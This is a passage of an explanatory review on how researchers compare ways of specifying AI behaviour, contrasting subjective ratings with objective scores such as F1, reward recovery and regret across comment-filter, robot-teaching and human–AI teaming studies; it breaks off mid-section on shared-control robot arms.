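# Subjective experience and objective performance as measures for comparing ways of specifying AI behaviour

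## What is compared, and what does each kind of measure record?

A specification method is a way of telling an AI system what to do. A person can demonstrate the behaviour, choose between samples of it, label examples, write rules, or describe it in a prompt. Researchers in human–computer interaction and robotics run experiments in which participants try several methods, or several versions of one, to find out which serves people better. They usually rely on two kinds of evidence. A subjective measure is a participant's own report of the experience, given as a rating, a ranking or an answer to a question. An objective measure is a score that researchers compute from what the system or the participant did.

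Subjective and objective measures do not always favour the same method. A person may enjoy using a method that produces a poor system, or find it tedious to use one that produces a good system. An experimenter who must state in advance which result will decide the comparison therefore needs to know what each measure records and omits.

The distinction between subjective and objective measures is older than present AI systems. Hornbæk (2006), in *Current practice in measuring usability*, reviewed 180 studies of user interfaces and separated the two by whether a measure depends on the user's perceptions and attitudes. He meant the distinction to help people choose measures and made no deeper claim about what is real. His clearest example is time, because a task can feel longer or shorter to a user than it measures on a clock, and a designer may have good reason to care about either the perceived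 or the measured time.

### One comment filter, five specifications

A video creator whose comment section fills with abuse might want a personal filter that removes the comments she does not want to see. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people with no programming experience each built such a filter using three methods, with 15 minutes for each.

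With labels, the user marks comments one by one as "Remove" or "Keep", and a statistical classifier infers the pattern. The software picks the comments the classifier is least certain about, so that each label is more informative. With rules, the user lists phrases, and the filter removes any comment that matches. One participant's rule caught comments that contained both a name for a political party and one of the words "kill", "dead" or "violence". With prompts, the user describes unwanted comments in ordinary language, and a large language model judges each comment against the description. One such prompt was "Remove off-topic texts such as self-promotion unrelated to the current conversation".

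Robotics relies more on two other methods, comparisons and demonstrations, and both would fit the filter. For a comparison, the software would show the creator two comments and ask which she would rather have on her page. For a demonstration, she would moderate the page by hand for an afternoon while the software recorded what she did. In this task a demonstration is hard to tell from a batch of labels, since deleting a comment also labels it. The difference is clearer when behaviour unfolds over time. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), participants took hold of a robot arm and guided it across a table as it carried a mug. One such motion gives information about the mug's tilt, its height above the table and its distance from a laptop and from people. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), participants instead saw two possible robot paths and picked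 the one they preferred. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), participants ranked three robot motions at a time, so each answer provided several comparisons.

Every specification method depends on a system that turns the person's input into behaviour. In the comment study, labels trained a simple classifier, rules ran as plain phrase matching, and prompts went to a version of GPT-4. If prompts score higher, the result reflects the combination of prompt and language model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test less common pairings. The three robot studies avoid this problem because they hold the form of input fixed. Tung and colleagues and Dennler and colleagues vary the algorithm that chooses which motions people see, while Merker and colleagues vary what the robot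 does or tells the person before it asks for a demonstration. These designs isolate causes better, but they test how to run one method well rather than which method to use.

### Scores for a filter

The simplest objective measure is task success, the share of tasks that end as they should. In the studies that Hornbæk reviewed, researchers counted the tasks that people completed, failed to finish in time or gave up on. For the robot, success might mean delivering the mug without spilling it. A comment filter's work has no single end point, so researchers score each decision against the ground truth, the record of what the person wants.

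Accuracy is the share of all decisions that agree with that record. Precision is the share of removed comments that the user did want removed. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), a kind of average that stays low if either is low.

In the comment study, participants wanted on average 35 of 100 test comments removed. On a hypothetical test set with exactly that split, Filter A removes 30 comments, 21 of them correctly, and Filter B removes 40, 26 of them correctly.

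| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 30 | 40 |
| Removed rightly | 21 | 26 |
| Removed wrongly | 9 | 14 |
| Unwanted comments missed | 14 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Each filter makes 23 mistakes, so their accuracy is the same. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. A filter that removed nothing would be 65% accurate here, even though its recall would be zero. Wang and colleagues relied on F1 because it gives no credit for harmless comments left alone, and their participants' labels were unbalanced in the same way.

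F1 ranks filter B higher, but it weights precision and recall equally, and not every creator would. A creator who hates to lose a harmless remark would prefer filter A, while one who never wants to read abuse would prefer B. Participants in the comment study split along these lines. An objective measure doesn't require the participant's opinion, but it does depend on the researcher's decision about which mistakes count.

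Match rate is the share of a person's held-out choices (those the system did not learn from) that the system predicts correctly. If the creator makes 40 held-out choices between pairs of comments and the system predicts 34 of them, the match rate is 85%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the useful range is from there to 100%. When the choices are whether to keep or remove a comment, match rate is the same as accuracy and has the same weakness on unbalanced sets.

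Objective measures can record the time a method takes as well as the quality of its results. Wang and colleagues saved a copy of each participant's filter every 30 seconds, which let them compare the methods after 5 and 10 minutes as well as at the end. The best method after 15 minutes may not be the best after 5, when many users would stop.

### Scores for a learned reward

In the robot studies the system learns a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to every possible course of behaviour. The robot then carries out whatever gets the highest number. All three studies assume that the formula is linear:

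R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is a list of features of the behaviour and w is a list of weights. For the delivery robot in the study by Tung and colleagues, the features were the length of the route and the distance it covered on paved ground, grass, asphalt and concrete. The weights represent what the person wants, and the system has to infer them from demonstrations or comparisons. Reward recovery is how closely the result reproduces the intended reward, or the behaviour it would produce. Doubling every weight doubles every reward without changing any decision, so a good score should not depend on the overall size of the weights.

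Researchers compute reward recovery in several ways. Dennler and colleagues compare the weights directly. Their "alignment" is the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true list of weights, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Tung and colleagues compare rewards instead: they calculate the reward of many combinations of features, once with the true weights and once with the learned ones, and report the correlation between the two sets of numbers. Written out, with t and e for the true and the estimated reward of each combination and bars for averages,

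r = Σ(t − t̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ(t − t̄)² · Σ(e − ē)²].

Regret evaluates only the behaviour that the learned weights select. It is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the selected one, so zero is perfect. Normalized reward puts the same idea on a fixed scale. Merker and colleagues average the true reward of the 20 test motions that the learned reward ranks highest, then express that average relative to the range of true rewards in the test set.

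A small example shows how far these scores can differ. A delivery robot has three routes, described by total length and length on asphalt, in hundreds of metres: (5, 3), (8, 1) and (12, 0). The user's true weights are −1 for length and −2 for asphalt, so the true rewards are −11, −10 and −12, and the middle route is best. Suppose the system learns weights of −1 and −1. It then values the routes at −8, −9 and −12 and wrongly takes the first. The cosine between the two lists of weights is 0.95, and the correlation of rewards over the three routes is 0.72. Regret is 1. On a scale from the worst route (0) to the best (1), the chosen route scores 0.5. A reported "reward accuracy" is therefore of little use unless the study names the formula and the set of behaviours it was computed over. Correlation in particular depends on that set, because adding a few routes that are terrible under any weights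 would raise it.

### Three sources of ground truth

Every score of this kind needs a record of what the person wants, and the studies get theirs in different ways.

An experimenter can assign participants an objective. Tung and colleagues told participants to keep the robot off asphalt roads and mentioned that grass might cost it more energy. They then wrote down the matching weights: −1.0 for path length, −0.1 for paved ground, −2.0 for grass, −5.0 for asphalt and −0.1 for concrete. Merker and colleagues stated four objectives at the start, repeated them before each condition, and gave them equal weight in the scoring. Assigning an objective provides the exact weights needed to compute a cosine or a regret, but participants are then conveying what someone else wants.

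The person's own earlier labels are a second source. In the comment study, each participant labelled 100 comments before building any filter, and the researchers asked them to judge consistently and to revise earlier labels if their criteria shifted. Participants built their filters with different comments, so memorising labels could not raise a filter's score. Such labels can be used to calculate accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but not measures such as regret, because they contain no weights.

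Finally, researchers can use choices the person makes after the specification is complete. Match rate is the natural score for these. Later choices come closest to measuring what matters to a user, which is whether the system will do what she wants next week, but they require a second round of data collection, and she may have changed her mind in the meantime. Each source has faults that can make the objective score less trustworthy than the subjective one.

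Performance can't be scored without a source to score it against. Dennler and colleagues measured alignment and regret on 100 simulated users, whose weights the researchers had drawn. For their 14 human participants, who taught the robots their own preferences, they report only ratings and rankings.

### What participants report

In most subjective measures, participants use a five-, seven- or nine-point scale to rate how much they agree with a statement. Satisfaction is the most general of these measures. One item Hornbæk found is "This software is satisfying to use".

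To measure overall preference, Wang and colleagues had participants rank the three systems for use in real life, and Merker and colleagues asked for a single favourite. A ranking makes people order the systems even if they see little difference between them. Ratings allow ties but depend on how generously each person uses the scale. The two methods can also disagree. Hornbæk cites a study in which five interfaces were ordered differently by "like the most" than by ratings of "I liked this interface".

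Workload is the effort and strain a person reports, usually on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire whose items include "How mentally demanding was the task?" Researchers often shorten it. The comment study used only four items, on mental demand, time pressure, effort and stress, so its workload figures can't be compared directly with those from the full index.

Perceived control is how far a person feels able to make the system behave as they want. A typical questionnaire item is "It's easy to make the software do exactly what I want". Dennler and colleagues use a similar item, "easy to get the robot to do what I want", but count it towards ease of use. Because questionnaires can put different labels on nearly the same item, readers have to look at the items to know what a study measured.

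Trust is a person's stated confidence in the system, so it is a subjective measure. The statement "I felt the method was reliable" comes close to expressing trust, and a filter study might ask people whether they agree with "I would let this filter run without checking it". Actually leaving the filter unchecked is reliance, and handing the decision over to it is delegation. A researcher can count both without asking anyone how they feel.

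Perceived understanding is how well a person believes they know what the system has learned. Wang and colleagues measured it with the statement "I felt that I had a good understanding of how my classifier works." They also picked one comment that the filter had wrongly removed and one that it had wrongly kept, and asked the participant to explain each mistake. Researchers can compare these explanations with how the filter actually works, whereas the statement records only the participant's belief.

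A participant may misread a single item or answer it carelessly, so researchers often write several items about the same thing and average the answers, which partly cancels chance errors. Such a multi-item scale is reliable if it gives consistent readings. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people who score high on one item also score high on the others. For k items with equal spread and an average correlation of r between them, alpha equals kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

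Dennler and colleagues built two scales of four items each. Their ease-of-use scale had an alpha of 0.89, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.67 between items. Their scale for whether the robot seemed to adapt had an alpha of 0.97, or an average correlation of about 0.89. The higher alpha does not clearly make the adaptation scale better, because all four of its items end with the same phrase about change over time through interaction, and people tend to give similar answers to similar sentences. Alpha is a measure of reliability based on how closely answers to the items correlate. Other evidence is needed to establish validity, which is whether the items measure what the scale is named for. Of the 112 studies in Hornbæk's review that measured satisfaction, only 10 reported any work on validity or reliability. His sample dates from around 2000, so the proportion may have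 improved since.

Items also differ in whether people rate the process of specifying or the system that results. The two ratings can be very different. Someone may find labelling fifty comments tedious and still like the filter it produces. Tung and colleagues measured process by having people rate the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me". Hornbæk's list includes an item about the result, "How do you judge the quality of the task outcome?" Dennler and colleagues argue that earlier work on learning preferences focused too exclusively on the robot's final behaviour, because the experience of teaching a robot also affects whether people adopt it. Many items, including the usual one for perceived control, mix process and result.

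What participants have seen before they answer matters as much as the wording of the questions. In the comment study, they spent three minutes looking at their filter's performance and its individual decisions before filling in the survey. Merker and colleagues gave no explicit feedback on performance, so their participants could judge how it felt to give demonstrations but had little way to know which ones taught the robot best. A preference that does not match the objective score therefore means something different in each study.

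### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Researchers who use this many measures can nearly always find one that favours the method they like. Wang and colleagues report four performance scores for three pairs of systems at three points in time, which makes 36 comparisons, not counting ratings. The standard safeguard is preregistration, a dated public plan that fixes the hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before the researchers see the data. The plan names a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the study's main claim succeeds. It may also name secondary outcomes, which can support or qualify the claim but cannot replace the primary one. Suppose a team claims that prompts give people more faithful filters than labels do, and makes F1 primary and satisfaction secondary. If F1 shows no difference but participants loved the prompts, the claim has failed, and the team may report the satisfaction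 only as a secondary finding. Some claims require success on two or more measures together, which researchers call co-primary outcomes. Published work uses these terms more loosely. Merker and colleagues describe reward improvement, workload and preference as three primary outcomes, but each belongs to a separate hypothesis, so one hypothesis can fail while the others succeed.

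## Do people prefer the method that captures their wishes best?

In six experiments published between 2024 and 2026, people tried several ways of telling a system what to do, or several versions of one way. Researchers recorded both the quality of the results and participants' opinions of the experience. Participants never clearly preferred a method that had produced worse results. In three experiments, however, they had no clear favourite even though one method had produced better results than the others. In one of those three, they also found the method with the lowest average F1 the least demanding to use.

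### Labels, rules and prompts

The comment-filter study by Wang and colleagues is the only one of the six that compares very different specification methods. Its 37 participants each built a filter from labels, from rules and from prompts. The researchers varied the order of the methods so that learning and fatigue would not favour any of them, and they did not count time spent waiting for the software towards the 15-minute limit. The finished filters differed as follows, on average:

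| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.205* | 0.141* |
| Prompts minus rules | 0.001 | −0.023 | 0.232* | 0.105* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | 0.097* | −0.027 | 0.036 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

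Prompts scored highest on F1. On average, participants reached 95% of their best F1 with prompts within five minutes, and at that point prompts led both other methods by about 0.16. Participants then made fewer changes to their prompts but kept adding phrases to their rules, and the rule filters partly caught up.

The lead in F1 came mainly from recall. Participants wanted about 35 of every 100 comments removed, so a recall advantage of 0.205 means prompt filters caught roughly seven more unwanted comments per 100 than label filters did. Accuracy hardly differed, so prompt filters must also have removed about seven more comments per 100 that participants wanted to keep. This exchange raises F1, but not every user would want it.

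Participants' opinions did not match the F1 scores. They rated labelling as significantly less mentally demanding and less frustrating than writing rules or prompts. A short usability questionnaire gave no significant evidence that they found prompts easier to use or better at meeting their needs. When participants ranked the methods for use in real life, similar numbers favoured each one, and no two methods differed significantly. They made these judgements after seeing how each filter performed.

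The researchers asked everyone for written reasons and interviewed 13 people at length. Many of the reasons concerned whether a person could put what they wanted into words. One participant trusted an algorithm to find the pattern in their labels more than they trusted themselves to describe it, and found prompts tiring because each attempt exposed another small thing to fix. Another knew exactly what they wanted to remove and resented making 50 small decisions to convey it. A third would use rules only for a particular distressing event, such as a bombing, where a short list of words would be enough.

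Other reasons concerned aspects of the result that F1 does not measure. One participant would rather read some unpleasant comments than live in an echo chamber, while another would happily lose harmless posts to avoid the unpleasant ones. One accepted that prompts caught more but still preferred rules, because they knew what the rules contained. Another worried that a written rule or prompt would stay fixed as their preferences changed, whereas a stream of new labels could reflect the changes. So a participant could care a great deal about performance and still prefer the method with the lower F1.

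Participants read an average of 53 comments while writing prompts, compared with 127 while writing rules and 133 while labelling. Neither F1 nor the workload ratings measure this practical advantage of prompts, which matters if the comments are abusive and people are using the filter to avoid reading them.

People in general may still prefer one method, despite the even split in the rankings. Wang and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a moderate difference in precision, which required 28 people, not a difference in rankings. With 37 people, a comparison of two ratings from each person has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a weaker general preference for prompts. The participants, mostly undergraduates, were also only imagining that their videos about gun control had gone viral. People who used a filter for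 months might care more about its mistakes and less about a tiring quarter of an hour.

### A benefit that arose after participants had finished

Merker and colleagues studied a smaller change, in how a robot asks for demonstrations. A fixed set of demonstrations had taught the robot to carry a mug but neglected one feature of the task, such as the distance to a laptop. The robot then requested more demonstrations in one of three ways. In the unguided condition, it gave no further information. In the rollout condition, it first performed the motion that scored highest under its learned reward. In the explanation condition, it named the neglected feature and asked the person to focus on it. Twelve people tried all three conditions and gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features.

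The new demonstrations raised the normalized reward by 0.021 in the explanation condition. In the other two conditions they made the robot's performance slightly worse, lowering the reward by 0.018 (unguided) and 0.016 (rollout). The advantage of explanations was highly significant but small, at about 4% of the range between the worst and best test motions.

Participants did not report a matching difference in experience. Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 25.6 with explanations, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 with rollouts. These differences were not significant. The paper's appendix describes a trend towards lower workload with rollouts, which does not fit these averages. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts and two preferred no guidance.

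Participants who preferred rollouts liked having a concrete motion to repair, and one said that changing an existing path slightly was easier than starting over. But participants often misidentified the neglected feature with rollouts, and the learned reward did not improve. Those who preferred explanations liked being told where to focus. One of the two who preferred no guidance said knowing what had confused the robot made them think harder about how to correct it.

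The gain in reward depended heavily on how the algorithm used the demonstrations. When a person had heard an explanation, the algorithm treated their new demonstrations as strong evidence about the named feature and weak evidence about the rest. It did the reverse with the original demonstrations. Without this weighting, the result in the explanation condition fell from 0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the explanation condition still had the best result, but the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183).

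There is good reason not to treat that last comparison as the fairest one. Nobody had told participants in the other two conditions which feature to attend to, so the algorithm would be assuming, without grounds, that they were attending to it. The original result therefore supports the combination of explanations and weighting, but gives much weaker support to the idea that explanations make people better demonstrators. Participants kept the mug about the same distance from the named object in all three conditions. Some took a request about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others moved as far away as they could.

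This may help explain why preferences split. Much of the benefit came from what the algorithm did after participants had let go of the arm. Without feedback on performance, they had little reason to favour the kind of request the algorithm could use best.

### Improving the questions without telling anyone

The same team's next experiment separates a change participants could notice from one the researchers did not announce. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Another 12 people watched pairs of simulated robot motions and chose the better of each pair, ten times for each of two neglected features. The robot used each answer to choose the next pair.

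The unannounced change was to the robot's prior, its starting belief about the reward weights. With the ordinary prior, the robot accepted everything the flawed demonstrations suggested, including misleading conclusions about the neglected feature. With the informed prior, it kept what the demonstrations had shown reliably, discarded what they suggested about the neglected feature, and assumed that irrelevant objects had weights near zero. The robot always picked the question it expected to be most informative, so with the informed prior it tended to show pairs that differed in the neglected feature.

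The noticeable change was an explanation, a message that named the neglected feature and asked people to focus on it. Participants tried all four combinations of prior and explanation (a 2×2 design). In the table, the effect on reward recovery is the average improvement over the baseline divided by the standard deviation of that improvement across people, so it shows how consistent the gain was.

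| | Effect on reward recovery | Workload (0–100) | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The informed prior improved the learned reward about as much as the explanation did, and using both improved it more. The prior had no effect on workload and no significant overall effect on how easy people found the choices or how well they understood the purpose of the questions. Explanations improved all three, but did not significantly change how far participants felt the questions covered what the robot needed to learn.

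The preference ranks match the order of workload exactly, with the lowest-workload method ranked best, but they follow reward recovery less closely. The informed prior alone has the worst average rank even though it produced a better reward than the baseline. The rankings did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.231), so this is only weak evidence that people judge by effort when they cannot see the result.

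Some participants disliked being told to focus on one feature. One was unsure how much priority to give it over the others, and another liked balancing the features themselves. The team's simulations support this complaint. When the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, the reward learned from simulated users who followed explanations improved quickly at first, then got worse as they answered more questions. Their answers taught the robot about the named feature but not how to balance it against the rest. This problem did not appear in the human participants' reward scores after ten questions, but their comments pointed towards it.

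Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of answering these questions with that of giving demonstrations in their earlier experiment, using only the conditions with explanations. Physical demand was far lower for comparisons, at 3.8 against 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but this difference was not significant and nearly disappeared when the researchers left out physical demand. This suggests that comparisons reduce physical effort, since people don't have to move a heavy arm, but don't reduce mental effort much. However, different people took part in the two experiments, and one group worked with a real robot while the other watched a screen.

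### What twelve people can show

With 12 participants, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. If each person rates two methods, the difference must be at least about 0.9 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. The study would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in three.

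A single vote per person is even less informative. In the demonstration study, 5 of the 12 participants preferred explanations, which is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 15% to 72%. Random choice among three options would give explanations a third of the votes on average, so at least 8 of the 12 participants would have had to pick them for a standard test to distinguish the result from chance. Even if half of all potential users preferred explanations, a study of this size would reach that threshold only about one time in five.

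Explanations lowered workload by about 7 points in the comparison study and by a non-significant 2.5 points in the demonstration study. The averages and test statistic from the demonstration study imply a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, so its data are consistent with a true reduction of 7 points or with a small increase. The null result therefore doesn't show that explanations have no effect on workload for demonstrations, or that their effect differs between the two methods.

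Small samples can also make subjective and objective measures seem to disagree when they don't. A reward score can have little random noise, because the researchers know the true weights and can repeat the calculation. In the demonstration study, they ran the learning procedure 100 times and took the median. Preferences vary from person to person, and each participant states only one. With the same 12 participants, researchers can therefore detect a tiny difference in reward but miss a substantial difference in preference. A significant reward result alongside a non-significant preference result does not show that people fail to value better performance.

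The demonstration study had only twelve participants, but that was enough to rule out a near-unanimous preference for explanations, so a designer could not assume that every user would want them. To show that people like two methods equally well, however, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

### Studies in which experience and results improved together

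Three other studies found that the method with better results was also easier to use. Tung and colleagues tested CRED, an algorithm that chooses which two robot paths to show a person. It starts with several very different guesses about how the person weighs different considerations, plans the best path for each guess, and picks the pair that should reveal the most about the person's preferences. It can also alter the scene, such as by replacing grass with gravel, if that would make the person's answer more informative.

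The researchers compared CRED with two other algorithms. One planned paths from the average of its current guesses and added some random variation. The other chose from randomly generated paths in randomly altered scenes. Each of 25 participants answered six comparisons per algorithm in each of two tasks, which were carrying coffee across a cluttered table and making a street delivery. The medians were:

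| | CRED | Average guess | Random paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, table task | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Reward correlation, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

CRED was significantly better in every comparison except reward correlation against random paths in the table task. Tung and colleagues write that participants preferred CRED, but they report only measures of workload and ease, not overall preference.

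The results for random paths suggest why ease and accuracy improved together. In simulations of the delivery task, random paths taught the robot about as well as CRED did, but with real people they did worse. Tung and colleagues note that the random paths were harder to interpret, and the algorithm did not require them to reach the destination. A simulated user applies the same formula to any pair of paths, however strange. A person who cannot make sense of the options finds the choice harder and is more likely to give an answer that misleads the robot.

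Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, studied people choosing between reward functions written by someone else. The 11 participants had experience with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 sample runs from a small grid world, where an agent has to find food and water, then chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences.

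In two of the three conditions, participants also saw a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares the expert's ranking of the sample runs with the ranking that a reward function would give them:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

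In the researchers' driving example, a reward function assigns 10 to a safe trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the function ranks this gamble above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings disagree on this pair and agree on the other five, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

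When participants saw only the reward functions and the expert's ranking, they picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time. The coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a chart of the two rankings raised it to 95%. Average workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with the chart as well. Most participants (73%) liked the version with the chart best. According to the abstract, 82% of users preferred the coefficient, but in the results section that figure is for a vote on which condition provided the most useful information.

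The study's design made this agreement likely. The expert's ranking was based on how long an agent avoided hunger, the same measure the researchers later used to judge the trained agents. The coefficient therefore summarized much of the evidence participants needed to choose correctly, so it is unsurprising that it made the decision easier and more accurate. Three participants chose perfectly without it, and took less time than they did with the chart.

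In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people demonstrated three tasks to a robot arm by guiding it by hand, using a joystick or making hand gestures. The robot then replayed each recorded motion, so the success rate reflects the quality of the demonstration, not what the robot could learn from it. When the task was to touch a measurement point with a probe, replays succeeded 83% of the time after hand guidance, 80% after joystick control and 72% after gestures. Wrapping a cable was harder, but the methods ranked in the same order, at 58%, 53% and 49%.

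Hand guidance also had the lowest average ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration, and participants were most satisfied with the quality of their teaching when using it. A probe demonstration took about 20 seconds by hand and about 40 with either of the other devices. All participants called hand guidance the easiest method, and five chose it for future use. Two preferred gestures, even though gestures had the lowest success rate on both these tasks.

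The exception was the simplest task, in which the robot picked up a peg and dropped it in a bowl. Participants succeeded 99% of the time with the joystick and 88% with hand guidance. The task required little turning of the wrist, so they avoided the joystick's main difficulty, having to break a motion into separate movements and rotations. The method people judge easiest overall can therefore work best on most tasks and still do worse on a particular one.

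### What the agreeing studies share

In all three studies, whatever made the work hard for people also made their input worse, and removing it improved both their experience and their input. Confusing pairs of paths were hard to judge and led to unreliable answers. Participants who had to predict a reward function's effects by reading it found the task demanding and often guessed wrong. People who had to translate an arm movement into joystick commands worked harder and, on the more delicate tasks, recorded slightly worse motions.

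The informed prior helped the robot choose better questions but did not make them easier to answer. In the comment study, the extra effort of writing a prompt seems to have been useful. A participant who labels comments makes many simple decisions and leaves the algorithm to find the pattern, while one who writes a prompt has to find the pattern first. That takes more thought, but it can give the system more information in a few minutes.

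The studies in which preference and performance agreed also kept the form of the input nearly constant. Within each study, participants compared paths, chose between reward functions or gave demonstrations. This may have made agreement more likely, because people did not have to weigh one kind of effort against another. It cannot be the whole explanation, since both studies by Merker and colleagues also kept the form of input nearly constant and found no clear preference.

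Agreement also depends on which subjective measure the researchers choose. Much of the agreement concerns workload and ease, which people can judge from what they have just done. Overall preference requires them to combine effort, results and personal taste in a single answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, explanations improved reward recovery, ease and workload, and only the rankings were inconclusive, so a researcher who left out the rankings would have reported complete agreement.

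Only one of the six studies, the comment study, tested whether a method captured the participants' own wishes. In the other five, the researchers told people what the robot should avoid, gave them an expert's ranking to match, or set them a physical task. Participants in the comment study specified what they wanted and saw how well each method had captured it, but they still did not agree on which method they would rather use.

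## Does feeling in control mean having control?

People may prefer a method with visible rules, as one participant in the comment study did, because it lets them change the system or because it makes them feel that they could. Perceived control is that feeling, while actual control is how far the system's behaviour changes in the intended direction when the person changes the input. Suppose a creator tells her filter to stop removing jokes. She has a lot of control over that behaviour if the filter then keeps nine of every ten jokes it used to remove, and none if it removes as many as before.

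Actual control also differs from performance. A filter could match the creator's wishes today but ignore every later instruction. It could also follow her instructions exactly and still perform poorly because the instructions are bad.

### A kitchen partner with settings

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tested whether people value control over an AI partner beyond the results that control brings. Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. The participant moved one chef and an AI moved the other. Both earned a point for each delivery.

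The researchers first had to train an AI that would respond to settings. They gave it the ordinary game reward R plus a bonus or penalty for particular acts:

r′ = R + ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + ω₃a₃

Each a is 1 when the AI has just performed the corresponding act (delivering a dish, adding an onion or plating a soup) and 0 otherwise. The researchers drew new random weights ω for every training game and let the AI observe them, so it learned to behave differently under different weights. After training, a person could set each weight to "Encourage" (1), "Neutral" (0) or "Discourage" (−1).

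In a first experiment, 59 people played with this AI and with a conventionally trained one. The new AI's weights were set to zero and hidden, so players had nothing to control. It scored better than the conventional AI in four of the five kitchen layouts, and people preferred it in the same four.

In the second experiment, 116 people played with three kinds of partner. Before each round with the controllable partner, they chose one setting for delivering dishes and another for adding onions. With the fixed partner, they could see but not change settings that the computer had picked at random. With the hidden partner, they saw no settings. Everyone received a bonus for each dish. In each of two kitchens, they played three rounds with every kind of partner, then chose a partner for a tenth round. After each round, they rated the partner on a 21-step scale.

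The table shows how many steps higher participants rated the two partners with visible settings than the one with hidden settings, for rounds with the same score. The last row shows how much ratings rose with each extra dish. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner | 1.76* | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Controllable partner | 2.09* | 1.55* | 1.39* |
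| One extra dish | 0.90* | 1.25* | 1.23* |

Seeing the settings was enough to make a partner seem predictable. Choosing them also made the partner seem more effective and enjoyable, by about as much as one extra dish did. People tended to pick the controllable partner for the last round, and the researchers' model predicted that this partner would receive most of the choices in every kitchen, even after accounting for the scores with each partner.

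Holding the score constant matters because people may like control for raising their score. If a controllable partner helped deliver six dishes and one with hidden settings helped deliver four, higher ratings might reflect the two extra dishes. When scores are equal, someone who cared only about dishes would have no reason to favour either partner. Any remaining preference must have another source, and the obvious candidate is being able to choose the settings.

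McDonald and Gonzalez accounted for differences in performance by including the score in a regression, which estimates its effect on ratings and subtracts it. This is weaker than designing the study so that the partners are equally good, because the score depends on how people used the controls. Someone who chose a poor setting and still delivered six dishes probably played unusually well, and may have enjoyed the round for that reason. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving each person with a fixed partner the settings that someone else had chosen. Both groups would then play with the same mix of partners, but only one would choose the settings.

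The ratings of effectiveness are also ambiguous. Participants may have rated a partner more highly because they had configured it, or the controllable partner may have contributed more to the same joint score.

Participants with visible settings also rated whether the partner had followed them. For each additional point on this scale, rated effectiveness was 0.55 points higher for fixed partners and 0.73 points higher for controllable ones. People seem to mind disobedience more when they gave the instruction. But these ratings are still opinions, and a partner told to add onions might have tried to but been blocked. To measure actual control, researchers would have to count how many onions the partner added under each setting.

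In three of the kitchens, participants often encouraged one behaviour and discouraged the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some indication that people gave up points for predictability. Participants may also not have known which settings were best, since they had only three rounds in each kitchen to try the nine combinations before the final choice.

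### Robots that share the steering

With a shared-control robot, a person can have less control over each movement and still get the intended result more easily. In Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, 18 people used a joystick to move objects with a robot arm. In the assisted conditions, the robot guessed which object the person wanted and blended its own command with theirs:

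u = (1 − α)u_person + αu_robot

The robot's share, α, grew with its confidence, up to a limit of 0.8. At that limit, moving the joystick had one-fifth of its usual effect.

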